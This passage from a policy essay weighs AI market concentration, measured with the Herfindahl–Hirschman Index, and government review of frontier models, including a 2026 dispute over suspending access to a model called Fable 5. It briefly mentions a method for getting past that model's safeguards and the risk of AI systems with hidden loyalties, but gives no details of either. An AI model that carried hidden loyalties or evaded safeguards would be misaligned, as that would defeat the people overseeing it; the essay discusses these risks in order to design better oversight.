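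Economists often measure the effect of such changes with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index. They square each company's percentage market share and add the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The table shows what could happen to an invented market with four developers.

| Situation | Market shares (%) | Calculation | Index |
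|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 | 3,000 |
| Costs drive out the two smallest, and the leader takes their customers | 70, 30 | 4,900 + 900 | 5,800 |
| Costs drive out the two smallest, and the others split their customers equally | 55, 45 | 3,025 + 2,025 | 5,050 |
| Only the two largest pay for reviews, and some of their customers leave | 36, 28, 22, 14 | 1,296 + 784 + 484 + 196 | 2,760 |

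The usual reply to the objection, shown in the last row, is to exempt small companies. SB 53 does this by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A well-designed threshold could even make a market slightly less concentrated. But a small company could build a very dangerous model, so a revenue threshold needs an exception for models with particular abilities.

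Governments could also pay for the reviews, perhaps with a levy on the largest developers. Start-ups would then face little cost beyond their own staff's time, and reviewers would not depend on fees from the companies they judge. But whoever controls the fund could cut it or direct it away from awkward subjects.

The market figures give some reason to doubt the objection. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and there were far more developers in April 2026 than in early 2024. However, the strictest duties cover only the most capable models, and the OECD did not try to measure the rules' effect. Heavier reviews might also have a different effect.

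The index also misses much about who gains power from AI. It is based on sales, so a developer that keeps its best model to itself can become much more powerful without changing the score. A market split equally among four developers would score 2,500 even if all four depended on the same chip supplier. The supplier would appear only in a separate calculation for chips, where a 90% market share produces a score of at least 8,100. The score for the four developers would also stay the same if one of them got early access to another company's hacking tool, or if a government took control of all four.

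### When the government gains the power

Another objection is that giving a government the power to review AI, as China does with its expert panels, may just move the concentrated advantage from a company to the state.

The American government had several conflicting roles in the Mythos dispute. The National Security Agency was already using the model in April. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the administration wanted wider access for itself, and two weeks later it was opposing wider access for companies. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. According to Bove, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in late April the White House was drafting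 guidance to let agencies get around that label and use Mythos.

None of this proves that the government restricted the models in June for its own advantage. Its stated worry, that hostile users could get past Fable 5's safeguards, may be reasonable. Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had shown it only a narrow method, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the order gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders had no good way to judge who was right. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

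Existing reviews are also weakest where a state could gain the most power. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for defence or national security, and Canada's Directive doesn't apply to the armed forces. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the danger of an automated army that obeys one leader without question, and such an army could fall outside both. Before a government gives AI control of weapons or policing, reviewers outside the chain of command could test whether the system would refuse illegal orders and whether anyone had given it hidden loyalties. Researchers have barely begun to develop the methods these tests would need.

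Some scholars want to divide oversight so that no single body controls it. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They would track how power moves between the four, including economic power, physical power and power over what people know. Institutions would then check one another, as in a federal system with separate branches of government. They assume a liberal democracy with a market economy, so their argument offers little guidance for China. One can also accept divided oversight without accepting that AI is an actor.

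In the June dispute, for example, an independent laboratory could have tested the method for getting past Fable 5's safeguards and reported what it found. The Commerce Department could still have acted at once, but its order would have expired after a week unless a judge extended it. Legislators from both parties could have seen any secret evidence. A separate inspector could have checked how the government itself was using Mythos and whether the restrictions gave its agencies an advantage.

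No country seems to have arrangements like these for frontier models, so nobody knows how well they would work. They would probably be slower than a single agency, and more people would know the secrets. They might also fail if one party controlled the government, the legislature and the courts.

Dividing power inside the United States would do little for other countries. The June order cut off Fable 5's customers around the world, and other governments had no formal part in the decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties in each. This would make it harder for one government to cut off the rest, but also to stop a dangerous model.
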